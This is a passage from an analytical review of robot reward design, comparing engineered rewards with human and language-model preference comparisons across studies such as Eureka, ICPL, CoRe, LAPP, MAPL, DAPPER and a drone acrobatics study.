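| Balanced | 0.534 m | 124.6 J | 0.196 rad |
| Following commands | 0.405 m | 169.6 J | 0.281 rad |
| Stability | 0.538 m | 132.4 J | 0.158 rad |
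| Saving energy | 0.624 m | 102.3 J | 0.187 rad |

Each setting improved its own measure by between 18% and 24% compared with the balanced one. The paper's headline improvements of 30.4% in energy, 38.7% in position error and 59.0% in tilt come from faster or slower runs. The setting that prioritised commands also used 36% more energy and tilted the body further. In the fast runs, the stability setting followed the route more closely than the setting meant to do so, with an average error of 0.92 metres against 1.19.

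### When a dial is enough

A dial is clearly better than comparisons when engineers can already measure the quality a user wants to change, such as speed, distance from people or energy use. A comparison provides at most one bit of information, whereas setting a dial with 11 positions can provide about 3.5 bits. The user can also turn the dial back the next day. Using comparisons to learn a reward for these qualities would mostly reproduce a formula that the engineer could have written down.

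This assumes that users understand what the dials do. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) consider numerical weights hard for people to specify, so they let language models set them from ordinary requests. They tested a wheeled robot in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. A request to keep away from people increased the robot's average distance from them in all three places, from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the kitchen.

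A setting meant to make a robot more efficient can make it slower. In the same kitchen, a request for efficiency shortened the robot's path from 3.26 to 2.96 metres but cut its average speed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. By these averages, the trip took more than twice as long. Anyone who compared the two trips would have noticed, but the study's 24 participants rated only the written rules and explanations and never saw the robot carry them out.

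Comparisons are more useful when people can recognise a quality but engineers have no formula for it, as with a gait that looks playful. Even then, engineers can make the weight on the learned quality adjustable. In *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation Incorporating Demonstrations*, de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) used D-REX to learn a reward from noisy copies of a path around a person that would be hard to describe mathematically. They made the weight on this reward adjustable, along with those for distance and efficiency, but kept the weight on reaching the goal without collisions fixed.

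The same design would work with a reward learned from people's comparisons. Engineers would need to collect comparisons only once for each quality, and each user could then decide how much of that quality they wanted. The navigation study tested only the adjustment, since a program generated the demonstration. The robot reproduced the path around a person who stood still, but the pattern became less recognisable when the person walked.

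## Language models as reward writers and as judges

In most of the studies so far, an engineer wrote the base reward and a person or a scripted teacher compared the behaviours. Language models can do both jobs. If a model can revise the reward code for a few cents, there is less reason to spend an hour answering comparisons. A model that compares the behaviours removes most of that hour. The choice between revising the reward and collecting comparisons then depends less on time and money than on which produces better behaviour.

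### Rewriting a reward to raise a score

*Eureka* (2023) is the usual baseline for later reward-writing systems. A language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several candidate rewards. A program trains a policy on each candidate and scores the policy with a fitness function, a fixed measure of success such as the distance a robot runs. The best candidate goes back into the prompt with a summary of its training, and the model writes the next batch. The original settings were five rounds of 16 candidates, or 80 trained policies.

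This loop doesn't require human comparisons, but someone has to supply the fitness function, and any faults in it affect which rewards the search selects. If the function only checks whether the block reached its target, a reward that encourages moving the table scores as well as one that encourages pushing the block. For some goals, such as a jump that looks human, nobody has a fitness function.

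### Letting people choose between programs

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitness function with a person's choices. The method, In-Context Preference Learning, starts with six reward programs written by a language model. It trains a policy on each and shows the person six videos, and the person picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the programs behind those two videos, the values each of their terms took during training, and a record of how earlier winners differed. It writes six new programs, and the cycle runs five times.

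Here the language model corrects the reward by editing a program. No network learns from the comparisons, unlike in the experiments where Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 write a base reward. In running tasks, the early programs mostly rewarded forward speed, while later ones added terms for staying upright and moving smoothly and changed the weights. An engineer can read these edits and check their effect in situations the videos didn't show. However, the model must infer why the person preferred a video, and no loss function penalizes the new program for disagreeing with that choice. The program can also use only quantities the simulator provides.

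Picking the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners adds four, for a total of 49. At ten seconds each, that is about eight minutes of human time. Participants spend much longer waiting, because every round requires six new policies. *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they waited several hours between rounds.

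The table shows scores on each task's own measure of success, where higher is better. The first column gives the best result from three methods that learn the whole reward from up to 15,000 comparisons. For the second, the language model wrote 30 programs without feedback. The third uses perfect labels based on the task score, and the last uses the choices of five volunteers.

| Simulated task | Learning from scratch | 30 programs, no feedback | 49 perfect comparisons | 49 human comparisons |
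|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged runner | 9.36 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid runner | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that their method needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than learning from scratch. Most of that advantage comes from the language model's ability to write rewards. Without any feedback, its programs matched the scratch methods on the four-legged runner and beat them on the other four tasks, by a very large margin on the two robot hands. The scores also favour the program-writing methods, because each score is the best result across all candidates, rounds and repeated experiments, and the scratch methods produced far fewer policies to choose from.

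The second column is the fairer control, since it used the same number of programs. Compared with it, human choices improved the score by 18.4% on average and perfect labels by 27.4%. But more than half of the average gain from human choices comes from the quadcopter, whose score changed by only 0.02, while the standard deviation between runs was about 0.3. Without the quadcopter, the average gain from human choices is about 9%, nearly all of it on the four-legged runner and the Shadow hand.

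With perfect labels, the method did about as well as a version of Eureka limited to the same number of programs. Telling the language model which policies scored best and worst was therefore enough, without the numerical scores. Identifying the worst policies may also be unnecessary, since a version that gave the model only the best program and its evaluation did about as well on most tasks. This would reduce the number of comparisons from 49 to 29, but that version did much worse at opening a cabinet.

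In the more interesting human test, which had no task score, a volunteer tried to make a simulated humanoid jump like a person. Many of the programs made the humanoid lift one leg and push off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a video in which the humanoid tried to use both legs but never left the ground. A fitness function that measured height would have ruled out this attempt, but by the fifth and sixth rounds it had led to a jump in which the humanoid first bent both legs and lowered its upper body.

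For comparison, the researchers had the language model write 36 programs without feedback in each of five experiments, and a volunteer chose the best resulting video. Twenty other people then watched one video from each method, and 17 preferred the jump guided by human choices. This is good evidence that the guided jump looked better, but weaker evidence of how reliably the method produces such jumps, because all 20 people judged the same two videos.

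The control also left out an easier way to correct the reward. After seeing the one-legged jump, the volunteer could have written one sentence asking the model to make the humanoid use both legs. Yu and colleagues suggest that future work let participants explain their choices. Rankings worked better than written requests in the gait study by Clark and colleagues, but gaits are harder to describe than a jump with both legs.

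### Choosing code and adding a learned reward

CoRe, the earlier example of code and a learned correction working well together, uses language models in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini writes reward code from a description of the task and its variables, without access to the simulator's code. Gemini 2.0 Flash compares videos of the robot. No person provides labels, so the "human intent" that Ni and colleagues refer to is Gemini's inference from the task description and a picture of the goal.

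In each of five searches, GPT-4.1 mini writes four versions of the reward. Eureka would train a policy on every version, but CoRe checks them against the labels already collected. Leaving ties aside, each version's score is

$$F(r)=\frac{\text{pairs in which } R(\text{preferred}) > R(\text{other})}{\text{all labelled pairs}}$$

where $R$ is the sum of the reward over a segment. A version that ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly beats one that ranks 70 correctly. This takes little computation, and the existing policy can carry on training with the new code. But the score counts only the order of the two totals. A version that barely ranks a pair correctly gets the same credit as one that does so by a wide margin, even though the margins can affect what the robot learns.

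Ni and colleagues introduced this rule because of a problem in a nail-hammering task. If the fitness function measures only how far the nail goes in, the search favours reward code that gives the nail a large weight, and the robot may then strike with the handle of the hammer. A judge comparing videos can penalise that, but only if the judge notices it.

The learned part of the reward is a network that scores camera images. Its loss has two terms:

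$$L=L_{\text{pref}}+\alpha\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(W^0\|R^0)+\mathrm{KL}(W^1\|R^1)\big]$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. For the second term, Gemini rates how important each frame is to completing the task. $W^0$ and $W^1$ are these ratings for the two segments, scaled to add up to 1, and $R^0$ and $R^1$ are the network's rewards for the same frames. The term encourages the network to give higher rewards to the more important frames, which partly makes up for a single label not showing which moment decided the choice. Without this term, the learned part's average success across the seven Meta-World tasks fell from 59% to 42%.

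The loss, as written in the paper, fits the network's output to the labels without adding the code reward. The network may therefore duplicate what the code already rewards, unlike the correction in a Residual Reward Model. The sum of the two is then closer to an average of two imperfect rewards than to a base reward with its errors corrected. This can still work well if the two rewards have different errors.

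The hammering results suggest that the final code and the learned part work better together than alone. Success was 54.0% with the code alone, 49.3% with the learned part alone and 98.0% with both. For inserting a peg, the rates were 88%, 36% and 100%. The hammering success rate doesn't show which end of the hammer the robot used, though, because a strike with the handle can also drive in the nail.

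Across the seven tasks, CoRe averaged 99.0% and the benchmark's dense engineered reward averaged 99.3%, a difference too small to be meaningful with three runs per task. Eureka averaged 75.5% with the same language model and the same number of code versions as CoRe, which was a quarter of the number Eureka originally used. RL-VLM-F, which learns its whole reward from a model's comparisons of single images, averaged 56.8% despite using ten times as many labels.

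CoRe therefore matched a good engineer's reward on these tasks, but that reward needed no labels. On three tasks with soft materials or liquid, CoRe beat the dense engineered reward at straightening a rope, but did slightly worse at folding cloth and clearly worse at carrying water. The rope task is the strongest case for the learned part, which on its own outperformed both the code and the engineered reward. A rope's shape is harder for an engineer to describe than the distance between a gripper and a button.

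A full training run cost $0.37 in model fees and took about two hours, only slightly longer than Eureka. A person could have given the 500 labels for a Meta-World task in less than an hour and a half. Ni and colleagues didn't try this, so it is unclear whether human labels would have produced a different reward. The researchers made the robot arm transparent in the training images so that the network would focus on the objects. This limits what any judge could teach the network. It can learn that a drawer should end up open, but it can't detect whether the arm swung dangerously on the way.

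The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to physical UR5 arms and ran each task 20 times. CoRe opened a drawer in 90% of trials, turned a dial in 70% and hammered in 80%. The best competing method on each task reached 80%, 45% and 35%. These results show that CoRe's policies transfer better than those of other automated methods. The physical trials included no policy trained on the dense engineered reward, the only one that had matched CoRe in simulation, so they don't show whether CoRe's policies also transfer better than those trained on an engineer's reward.

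### Adding a model's judgement to an engineered reward

Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LAPP*, kept the engineer's reward and used a language model only as the judge. The robot trains on

$$r=\beta\,r_p+r_E$$

where $r_E$ is the engineered reward and $r_p$ is a reward learned from GPT-4o mini's comparisons. The weight $\beta$ was 1 on every task except a backflip, where the researchers raised it to 50 because some of the engineered terms were large.

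GPT-4o mini reads tables of numbers rather than seeing the robot. The tables cover 24 steps of each trajectory and include the body's speed, height and tilt and which feet are touching the ground. A prompt lists criteria for a good trajectory and encourages the model to change which ones it prioritises during training, for instance by favouring standing up first and gait later. The learned reward is trained only on recent trajectories so that it can follow these changes.

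To allow for bad labels, the training assumes that the model answers at random 15% of the time:

$$P'=0.85\,P+0.075$$

$P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the label. The formula assumes that only 7.5% of labels are wrong, since half of all random answers are right by luck, and it never gives a label a probability below 7.5%. If the learned reward gives a label a probability of 1%, the adjustment lowers the loss from 4.6 to 2.5, so a mistaken label distorts the reward less.

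Unlike many others, this study includes a control policy trained on the same engineered reward without the comparisons. On three tasks with a pair of simulated robot hands, adding the model's judgements raised success from 92% to 99% for pouring from a kettle, from 91% to 97% for passing a ball, and from 96% to 99% for turning a cup. They also sped up learning on flat ground, stairs and obstacles, but not on slopes or waves, which every method learned quickly.

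Language also gave some control over how a four-legged robot walked. When asked for quick steps, the robot took 4.54 steps a second, compared with 3.06 when Eureka wrote the reward. When asked for slow steps, it took 1.67 a second, compared with 2.38 with Eureka. It took 2.78 with the engineered reward alone, but nobody had adjusted that reward for either request. The engineered reward already contained a term for long steps, with a threshold of half a second in the air, and an engineer could have tried changing that threshold. For another request, a bounding gait, the researchers measured success with a short formula for how well the feet moved in pairs, which an engineer could have added to the reward.

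In the paper's most striking result, a backflip, a simulated Unitree Go2 rotated through the full 360° with the model's judgements, but only 49.0° on average with the engineered reward alone and 52.8° with Eureka's. All three methods had the same help in training: the robot learned to jump first, started some attempts already in the air, and was lighter than in the final test.

Jian and colleagues conclude that explicit reward engineering works poorly for such complex movements, but a flaw in their reward code may be a simpler explanation. Two of its 13 terms reward backward rotation ten times as much as they penalize forward rotation. A robot that rocks back and forth therefore gains points on every cycle, much like the bicycle that learned to ride in circles. The policy trained on this reward did learn to jump and rock its body. If the penalty had been as large as the reward, rocking would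 have gained no points from these terms. The researchers didn't test that change, so the experiment shows that a model's judgements overcame a flawed reward, but not whether an engineer could have fixed the flaw in a few minutes.

The original experiments also didn't test the learned reward without the engineered one. *MAPL*, a later study described next, removed the engineered reward from LAPP, and the resulting version failed to learn useful walking on any of four terrains. This version used a newer language model as its judge, so an outdated model doesn't explain the failure. LAPP's learned reward works as a correction to the engineered reward but apparently can't replace it.

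### Dropping the engineered reward

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, argue that a single overall judgement asks too much of a language model. If one trajectory follows its commands better and another is steadier, the model has to decide how much each quality matters before it can answer. Their method asks GPT-5-mini separately which trajectory is better at following commanded velocities, which is more stable and which is smoother. A network with three outputs learns a score $\sigma_i$ for each quality, and the researchers add them with fixed weights:

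$$\sigma(s)=\lambda_{\text{vel}}\,\sigma_{\text{vel}}(s)+\lambda_{\text{stab}}\,\sigma_{\text{stab}}(s)+\lambda_{\text{smooth}}\,\sigma_{\text{smooth}}(s)$$

The reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is the change in this total, $\sigma(s')-\sigma(s)$. This is potential-based shaping without the discount factor $\gamma$, and the missing factor makes a difference:

$$\sigma(s')-\sigma(s)=\underbrace{\gamma\,\sigma(s')-\sigma(s)}_{\text{shaping}}+(1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s')$$

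The first part, the shaping term, guides learning without changing the best policy, at least in runs that don't end early. The second part is the score itself, multiplied by 0.01 because the experiments use $\gamma=0.99$, so the robot still trains to keep the score high. Performance fell substantially on all four terrains when the robot trained on the plain score without shaping.

The method used 500 pairs of trajectories to train a simulated Go2 to walk on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles. Its policies followed velocity commands about as well as policies trained on an expert's reward, and better on some terrains. Reward code written by a language model from the same prompts did worse. Each result is the average of five training runs, all in simulation.

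The comparison with the expert is limited because the main score measures only how well the robot follows commands, while the expert's reward also limits joint forces, sudden accelerations and collisions. A policy that gives up a little accuracy to protect the motors would therefore score worse. Chen and colleagues report that their robot also kept its body closer to the correct height than the expert's did, but their prompt for stability specifies a height of 0.34 metres and the expert's reward has no term for height. A fair control would have added that term to the expert's reward.

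The height is one of several engineered details in the prompts, although the paper describes its criteria as free of domain-specific engineering. The velocity prompt weights forward and sideways speed three times as heavily as turning and encourages a trot, a diagonal gait. The smoothness prompt supplies a precalculated sum of the changes in the joint commands and a measure of stumbling. The researchers also chose which measurements the model would see for each question.

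The weights also require engineering. The researchers set the weights for velocity and stability to 1.5 and 1.0 on all terrain, but set smoothness to 0.1 on flat ground and waves and to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. In their tests, varying the velocity and stability weights changed the result little, but a large smoothness weight made the robot walk badly. Someone still has to know that smoothness matters less than velocity and stability, and that it matters more on stairs than on flat ground.

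Setting three weights is easier than balancing the ten terms of the expert's reward, and the prompts stay the same on every terrain. However, a program could already measure most of what the language model judges. The velocity question, for example, is which robot stayed closer to its commanded speed, and a program can answer that exactly by subtraction. A network trained on the language model's answers to this question learns a formula that the engineer had more or less written into the prompt.

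### How accurate the model's labels are

Ni et al. and Chen et al. both checked labels against an engineered measure. For the videos in CoRe, the model picked the one with more task progress in 51.5% of pairs, picked the wrong one in 15.0% and gave no preference in the rest. The table leaves out CoRe's no-preference pairs to make the two studies easier to compare.

| Study | What the model compared | Question | Agreement |
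|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Single images | Task progress | 73% |
| Ni and colleagues | Videos | Task progress | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | Numerical states | Overall quality, LAPP's prompt | 68% |
| Chen and colleagues | Numerical states | Overall quality, their own criteria | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues | Numerical states | Following commands | 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | Numerical states | Stability | 76% |
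| Chen and colleagues | Numerical states | Smoothness | 98% |

The figures from Chen and colleagues come from 100 pairs, so the gap between 63% and 68% could be chance. The 68% suggests that LAPP's assumption of 7.5% wrong labels is much too optimistic, although the test probably used a different language model. The three separate questions look much easier, but the comparison favours them, partly because the model could answer the smoothness question largely by comparing numbers that a program had already added up. An overall judgement also has to match the expert's trade-offs between qualities, which the separate questions leave to the hand-set weights.

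These error rates are high compared with those in earlier experiments. Reversing one label in ten severely hurt PEBBLE's performance on the button task, whereas CoRe still reached 99% with about 23% of its definite labels wrong. The code reward probably helps, because it gives the robot useful guidance even where the labels are poor. The mistakes may also have been mostly in close cases, where they do less harm, but Ni and colleagues don't report which pairs their judge got wrong.

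Consistent mistakes are more worrying because collecting more labels doesn't remove them. MAPL queries the model several times per question and takes the majority answer, which helps only when the model's answers vary. Voting wouldn't correct a model that always failed to account for a moving table.

Agreement with an engineered measure also can't show whether a judge adds anything to that measure. A judge that agreed perfectly would only reproduce the formula, and one that correctly penalised a moving table would score lower if the formula ignored the table. To test whether a judge adds anything, people would have to label the same pairs, particularly those where the model and the formula disagree. It would also help to know whether a model that omits a term when writing a reward tends to miss the fault that term would have penalised when judging. Ni and colleagues used models from different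 companies for the two jobs, which may reduce this overlap, but they didn't measure it.

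## Whether comparisons add value over engineering alone

The claim that comparisons are mainly useful as corrections depends on five premises:

1. Engineers can cheaply write most of a robot's reward. If they can't, there is little worth correcting.
2. People can judge what is missing more easily than an engineer can write it. If they can't, the engineer should write it.
3. Learning the missing part takes fewer comparisons than learning the whole reward. If it doesn't, the base reward saves nothing.
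4. The correction leaves the good part of the base reward intact. If it doesn't, repairing one fault may cause another.
5. Another round of engineering would cost more than the comparisons. If it wouldn't, the engineer should carry on editing.

Researchers have tested the third premise in many experiments and the fifth in hardly any.

### How much of a reward engineers can write

Rough rewards for simple arm movements can be written quickly. The distance heuristics that Cao and colleagues used take minutes to write, and on several tasks a robot can learn much of the skill from them alone. Language models write rewards even faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run in which a language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. After a million training steps on each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded. All eight rewards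 had passed the same checks before training, so finding out which ones worked took eight training runs.

There is more reason to doubt that engineering alone is enough on harder tasks. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In 13 of them, some terms rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of its results. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The researchers also devised eight sanity checks for rewards, and most, sometimes all, of the published rewards failed the tests in the first three.

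One of those checks asks how much risk a reward accepts. In an invented example, a car earns 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing. Driving is worthwhile under this reward if

$$10(1-p) - 100p > 0$$

where $p$ is the probability of a crash. The car should therefore set off even if it crashes on one trip in twelve. Comparisons of single trips may not reveal this fault, just as a perfect teacher's answers couldn't show whether the earlier gamble was worth taking.

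Engineers also have trouble telling how good their rewards are. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Booth and colleagues found in computational experiments that trial and error can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. The experts they observed designing rewards typically considered how good each action was in each state, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward over a run. The bonus for touching the block in the earlier pushing example is this kind of mistake, because each touch seems helpful but a dozen touches score more than finishing the task.

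The first premise therefore holds in a weak form. Engineers can write a reward that gets a robot started with little effort, but finding out whether that reward is nearly right takes a lot of work.

### What people can judge

In Torne and colleagues' table-setting task, policies trained on successful runs put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. A formula that measures careful placement from camera images would be hard to write, but anyone watching can see when a policy drops a plate.

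Other faults are easier to specify in a reward than to spot by watching the robot. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors watched policies and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's score on simulated arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Faults in the benchmark's rewards may explain part of this gap, but the score also depended on quantities such as contact force and forward speed, which are hard to estimate from a video. If an engineer can measure the force on a patient's arm, a limit on that force is better than a viewer's impression of it.

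For comparisons to help, people also have to agree with each other, or at least with the robot's owner. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for how natural the movement looked. They agreed more easily about the humanoid, giving it the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings and reporting high confidence in all 73. Two raters provide limited evidence, but their ratings suggest that comparisons are more reliable for removing glaring faults than for refining a movement that already looks acceptable.

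### A drone trained from comparisons alone

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, by Merk, Geles and colleagues, challenges the idea that comparisons work only as corrections. The task was to fly a drone in repeated vertical loops. An engineered reward for this manoeuvre favoured speed along a circle and penalised leaving the circle's plane or giving jerky commands. The researchers withheld this formula from the learner and trained the reward only on comparisons.

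Their method, REC, trains five reward networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It replaces the Bradley-Terry model with

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average total reward the networks give a clip, $s$ is the uncertainty of that total, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 2 and both uncertainties are 1, the probability of preferring the better clip is 92%. If both uncertainties are 3, it falls to 68%. The Bradley-Terry model would give 88% in both cases. The drone also earns a bonus in situations where the networks disagree. Without a base reward to guide it, it often failed to get past an initial half-flip, and the bonus encourages it to try something else.

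One person provided 1,000 labels for 1.25-second clips, and labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the person agreed with the engineered reward on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), where guessing would give 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that the engineered reward misses qualities people care about, such as smoothness and timing.

That may be true, but the figure doesn't establish it. Nobody else labelled the same pairs, and the annotator didn't label them twice, so it is unclear how consistently people can judge such short clips. The program also chose many pairs because its networks' predictions for them differed, and these probably included more closely matched pairs than a random sample would.

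The study's other main result came from a separate experiment in which the engineered reward supplied the labels. With 1,000 of these labels, REC scored 382 on average and an older preference method scored 239. A policy trained directly on the engineered reward scored 432. REC reached 88.4% of that score and the older method reached 55.2%. Each average covers only three training runs, with standard deviations of 81, 158 and 191, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

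The two results are hard to combine. If the formula matches people's judgments only 60.7% of the time, scoring well on it is weak evidence that people would like the flight. If the formula is a good measure of flight quality, the engineer already had a reward that worked better than the comparisons. The policy trained on human labels has no score, because the researchers assumed no ground-truth reward for it. They could have asked other people to compare its flights with those of the engineered policy, but they didn't report such a test.

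Policies from all four training setups, including the one trained on the engineered reward, flew loops on a real 220-gram quadrotor. The comparisons were therefore sufficient for the task, but the experiment doesn't show that they produced better flight than the engineered reward. Stronger evidence that comparisons add value comes from a vertical figure of eight, which the drone learned from human comparisons with the same settings and no reward formula. An engineer might have adapted the circle formula to two circles, but the comparisons made that unnecessary.

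Even here, adding an engineered term would have been sensible. Merk and colleagues point out that an annotator can't see thrust commands or energy use, and that a manoeuvre's quality can look different from another camera angle. The formula's penalty for jerky commands covers part of what the annotator misses.

### Asking about one quality at a time

Torne and colleagues' Freeform Preference Learning is another challenge, because its reward on a physical arm came entirely from human comparisons. People judged qualities such as speed and hygiene separately. The table shows each method's average success on four tasks, with 20 trials per task.

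| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 31% |
| Imitating the demonstrations and successful later runs | 37% |
| One overall comparison per pair of videos | 33% |
| Overall comparisons, with many more pairs | 34% |
| Separate comparisons for each quality | 75% |

Overall comparisons, the kind used in most of the experiments on corrections, did no better than keeping only the successful runs, and collecting several times as many hardly helped. When plating toast, for example, one run might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. People found it hard to say which was better overall, and the policies trained on their answers succeeded in at most 10% of trials. Success reached 70% when people answered separate questions instead of making one overall judgment. Labeling was also about 1.85 times faster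 per label with separate questions, because one viewing produced several answers.

In a simulated task where the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, overall comparisons produced 73% to 79% success, compared with at most 17% for methods that learned from success and failure. But the qualities people judged included the order of placement and whether anything had fallen. A simulator can check both exactly, so an engineer could have written a reward for them.

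Besides comparisons, the method also relied on a pretrained vision-language-action model for the physical arm and, in three of the four tasks, on between 100 and 148 demonstrations. Comparisons taught the robot which behaviour was better, but it already had examples of how to move. Still, it could combine what it had seen. In another simulated task, it learned to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly after seeing fast placements only on the left-hand one.

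Together with the drone study, this is good evidence that comparisons can define a whole task without a base reward. Using them as a correction is easier to defend on the grounds that people may save time by using comparisons only for the part of the reward that engineers can't write.

### How much a base reward saves

The best-supported premise is that correcting an existing reward takes fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. With 1,000 comparisons on the button task, Cao and colleagues' corrected reward kept nearly all of its success, while learning from scratch lost much of its success. Reward repair also outperformed learning from scratch in early rounds on three of its four tasks.

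A base reward can also help when labels are wrong. In the revised paper by Cao and colleagues, with 15% of the labels reversed, the method with a heuristic base succeeded 46% of the time and the baseline without one 2.3%. Real mistakes may do less harm than these reversals, because people mostly err on close pairs. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) asked five people which of two walking robots was closer to a reference video. Excluding pairs that people declined to judge, their answers were more than 80% accurate even for the most similar pairs, and all were correct for sufficiently different pairs.

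But needing fewer comparisons matters less if a person can provide enough of them in an afternoon. The drone learned its manoeuvre from scratch in under five hours, including training. A base reward that cut the number of comparisons by 90% would have saved a few hours of one person's time, and an engineer might have spent that long writing and testing that reward.

### Protecting the part that already works

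Keeping the base formula fixed doesn't guarantee that the robot will still behave as the formula encourages, because a large enough correction added to it can outweigh any of its terms. The penalties in reward repair and the frozen network in FLoRA reduce this risk, but neither removes it.

Kadokawa and colleagues protect the engineered part in a different way. Their four-legged robot must walk forward at 1 metre per second without drifting sideways, turning or colliding with anything. These requirements are constraints instead of terms in the reward. For each one, the program counts the steps on which the robot is outside the permitted margin:

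$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|x_t-x^*|>g\,\big]\le 10$$

Here $x_t$ is a measured value such as forward speed, $x^*$ is its target, $g$ is the margin and $T$ is 128 steps. Within these limits, the robot trains on a reward learned from comparisons of its posture and gait. If the rewards were added together instead, and labellers strongly preferred a slow, prancing walk, a high enough reward for prancing could make up for walking at half speed. A constraint prevents this trade if training enforces it.

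This makes DAPPER closer to a hybrid than to learning from comparisons alone, even though it has no base reward in the usual sense. Its designers argue for the same division of labour as the correction claim, with engineers specifying what is easy to define and comparisons teaching style. They didn't test the constraints alone or train without them, so their experiments don't measure how much this division helps.

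The rest of the method is meant to make questions easier to answer. After every ten questions, the program trains a new policy from scratch, which makes the clips more varied than those from a single policy that changes gradually. A second network learns which pairs people can tell apart, and the robot earns extra reward for behavior that is easy to distinguish from that of earlier policies. In simulation, this reduced the number of questions to about a tenth of what earlier methods needed. The researchers then transferred a crawling gait to a real ANYmal robot.

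The main experiments used comparisons to teach qualities such as body height, tilt and foot timing, and a program chose between robots by measuring how far each was from target values. An engineer who knew that the body should be 45 centimetres high could have rewarded that height directly. People who don't know the number could still recognise a posture they like, but these experiments didn't test that.

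### The cost of another round of engineering

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how well practitioners can tune a reward by hand. Eleven people who used reinforcement learning in their work set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Each time they changed the weights, they saw the total reward of each clip.

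Six of the participants also received a single score for how well their reward agreed with the expert. When there are no ties, this score is

$$\frac{\text{pairs ordered correctly}-\text{pairs ordered wrongly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so a reward that orders 12 of 15 pairs correctly scores 0.6. The researchers then trained policies on each participant's final reward. Those policies landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. Participants with the score also reported 30% less mental workload.

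The sample is very small. The second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one of its five participants designed a reward that nearly always worked and the other four designed rewards that almost never did. Still, four failures among trained practitioners support the premise that rewards are hard to engineer. People adjusted the weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with it.

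The study made engineering harder than usual in one respect, because participants had to choose their final weights without training a policy and watching it, which is how most engineers discover faults. It also gave both groups the expert's comparisons, so neither relied on engineering alone. However, the study does suggest that comparisons can help an engineer edit a formula without any learned correction. CoRe similarly selects reward code by how well the code agrees with labels.

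Automated engineering takes less human time, but it doesn't improve indefinitely. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because language models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms instead of changing the reward's structure. Of 30 proposed improvements to the procedure, only four clearly helped. When such a search stalls, a person might supply the missing idea through a comparison, but they might also supply it through a sentence such as "don't move the table".

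Both approaches also require training time. In DAPPER, a person took about 7 seconds per answer, or a little over a minute for ten, while training the next policy took 12 to 13 minutes. Because the method needs hundreds of answers, it trains tens of policies. An engineer who could retrain the robot that many times would have many chances to correct a reward weight. A fair test of the two approaches would therefore have to count training runs as well as hours of human work.

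Comparisons are most likely to take less work than engineering when the user can't program or name what is wrong. The gait study by Clark and colleagues supports this, because ranking four examples worked better than requesting changes in words, but it involved five users and no engineer. Learning from comparisons also requires engineering. Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that DAPPER depends on carefully chosen features, and MAPL depends on detailed prompts and weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that manual editing is slow and needs expertise.

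### What scripted teachers can't show

Most of the evidence for corrections comes from scripted teachers, which label comparisons using an engineered reward $r^*$. Using this evidence to argue that comparisons add value over engineering alone is circular, because an engineer who has $r^*$ can train on it without collecting labels. These experiments can show, for example, that correcting a reward takes 500 labels where learning one from scratch takes 5,000, but they can't show that the 500 labels were worth collecting.

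The one exception is when $r^*$ only marks success at the end of a run. A reward learned from its labels might then give more guidance along the way and train the robot faster, but many of the robot experiments use a dense $r^*$ that already gives such guidance.

The problem is worse when $r^*$ itself is faulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that, under the benchmark rewards for humanoid walking and crawling, simple scripted controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much as the high-scoring learned policies. A teacher using those rewards would accept hopping backwards as a good way to walk, and a correction that learned to agree with that teacher would count as a success.

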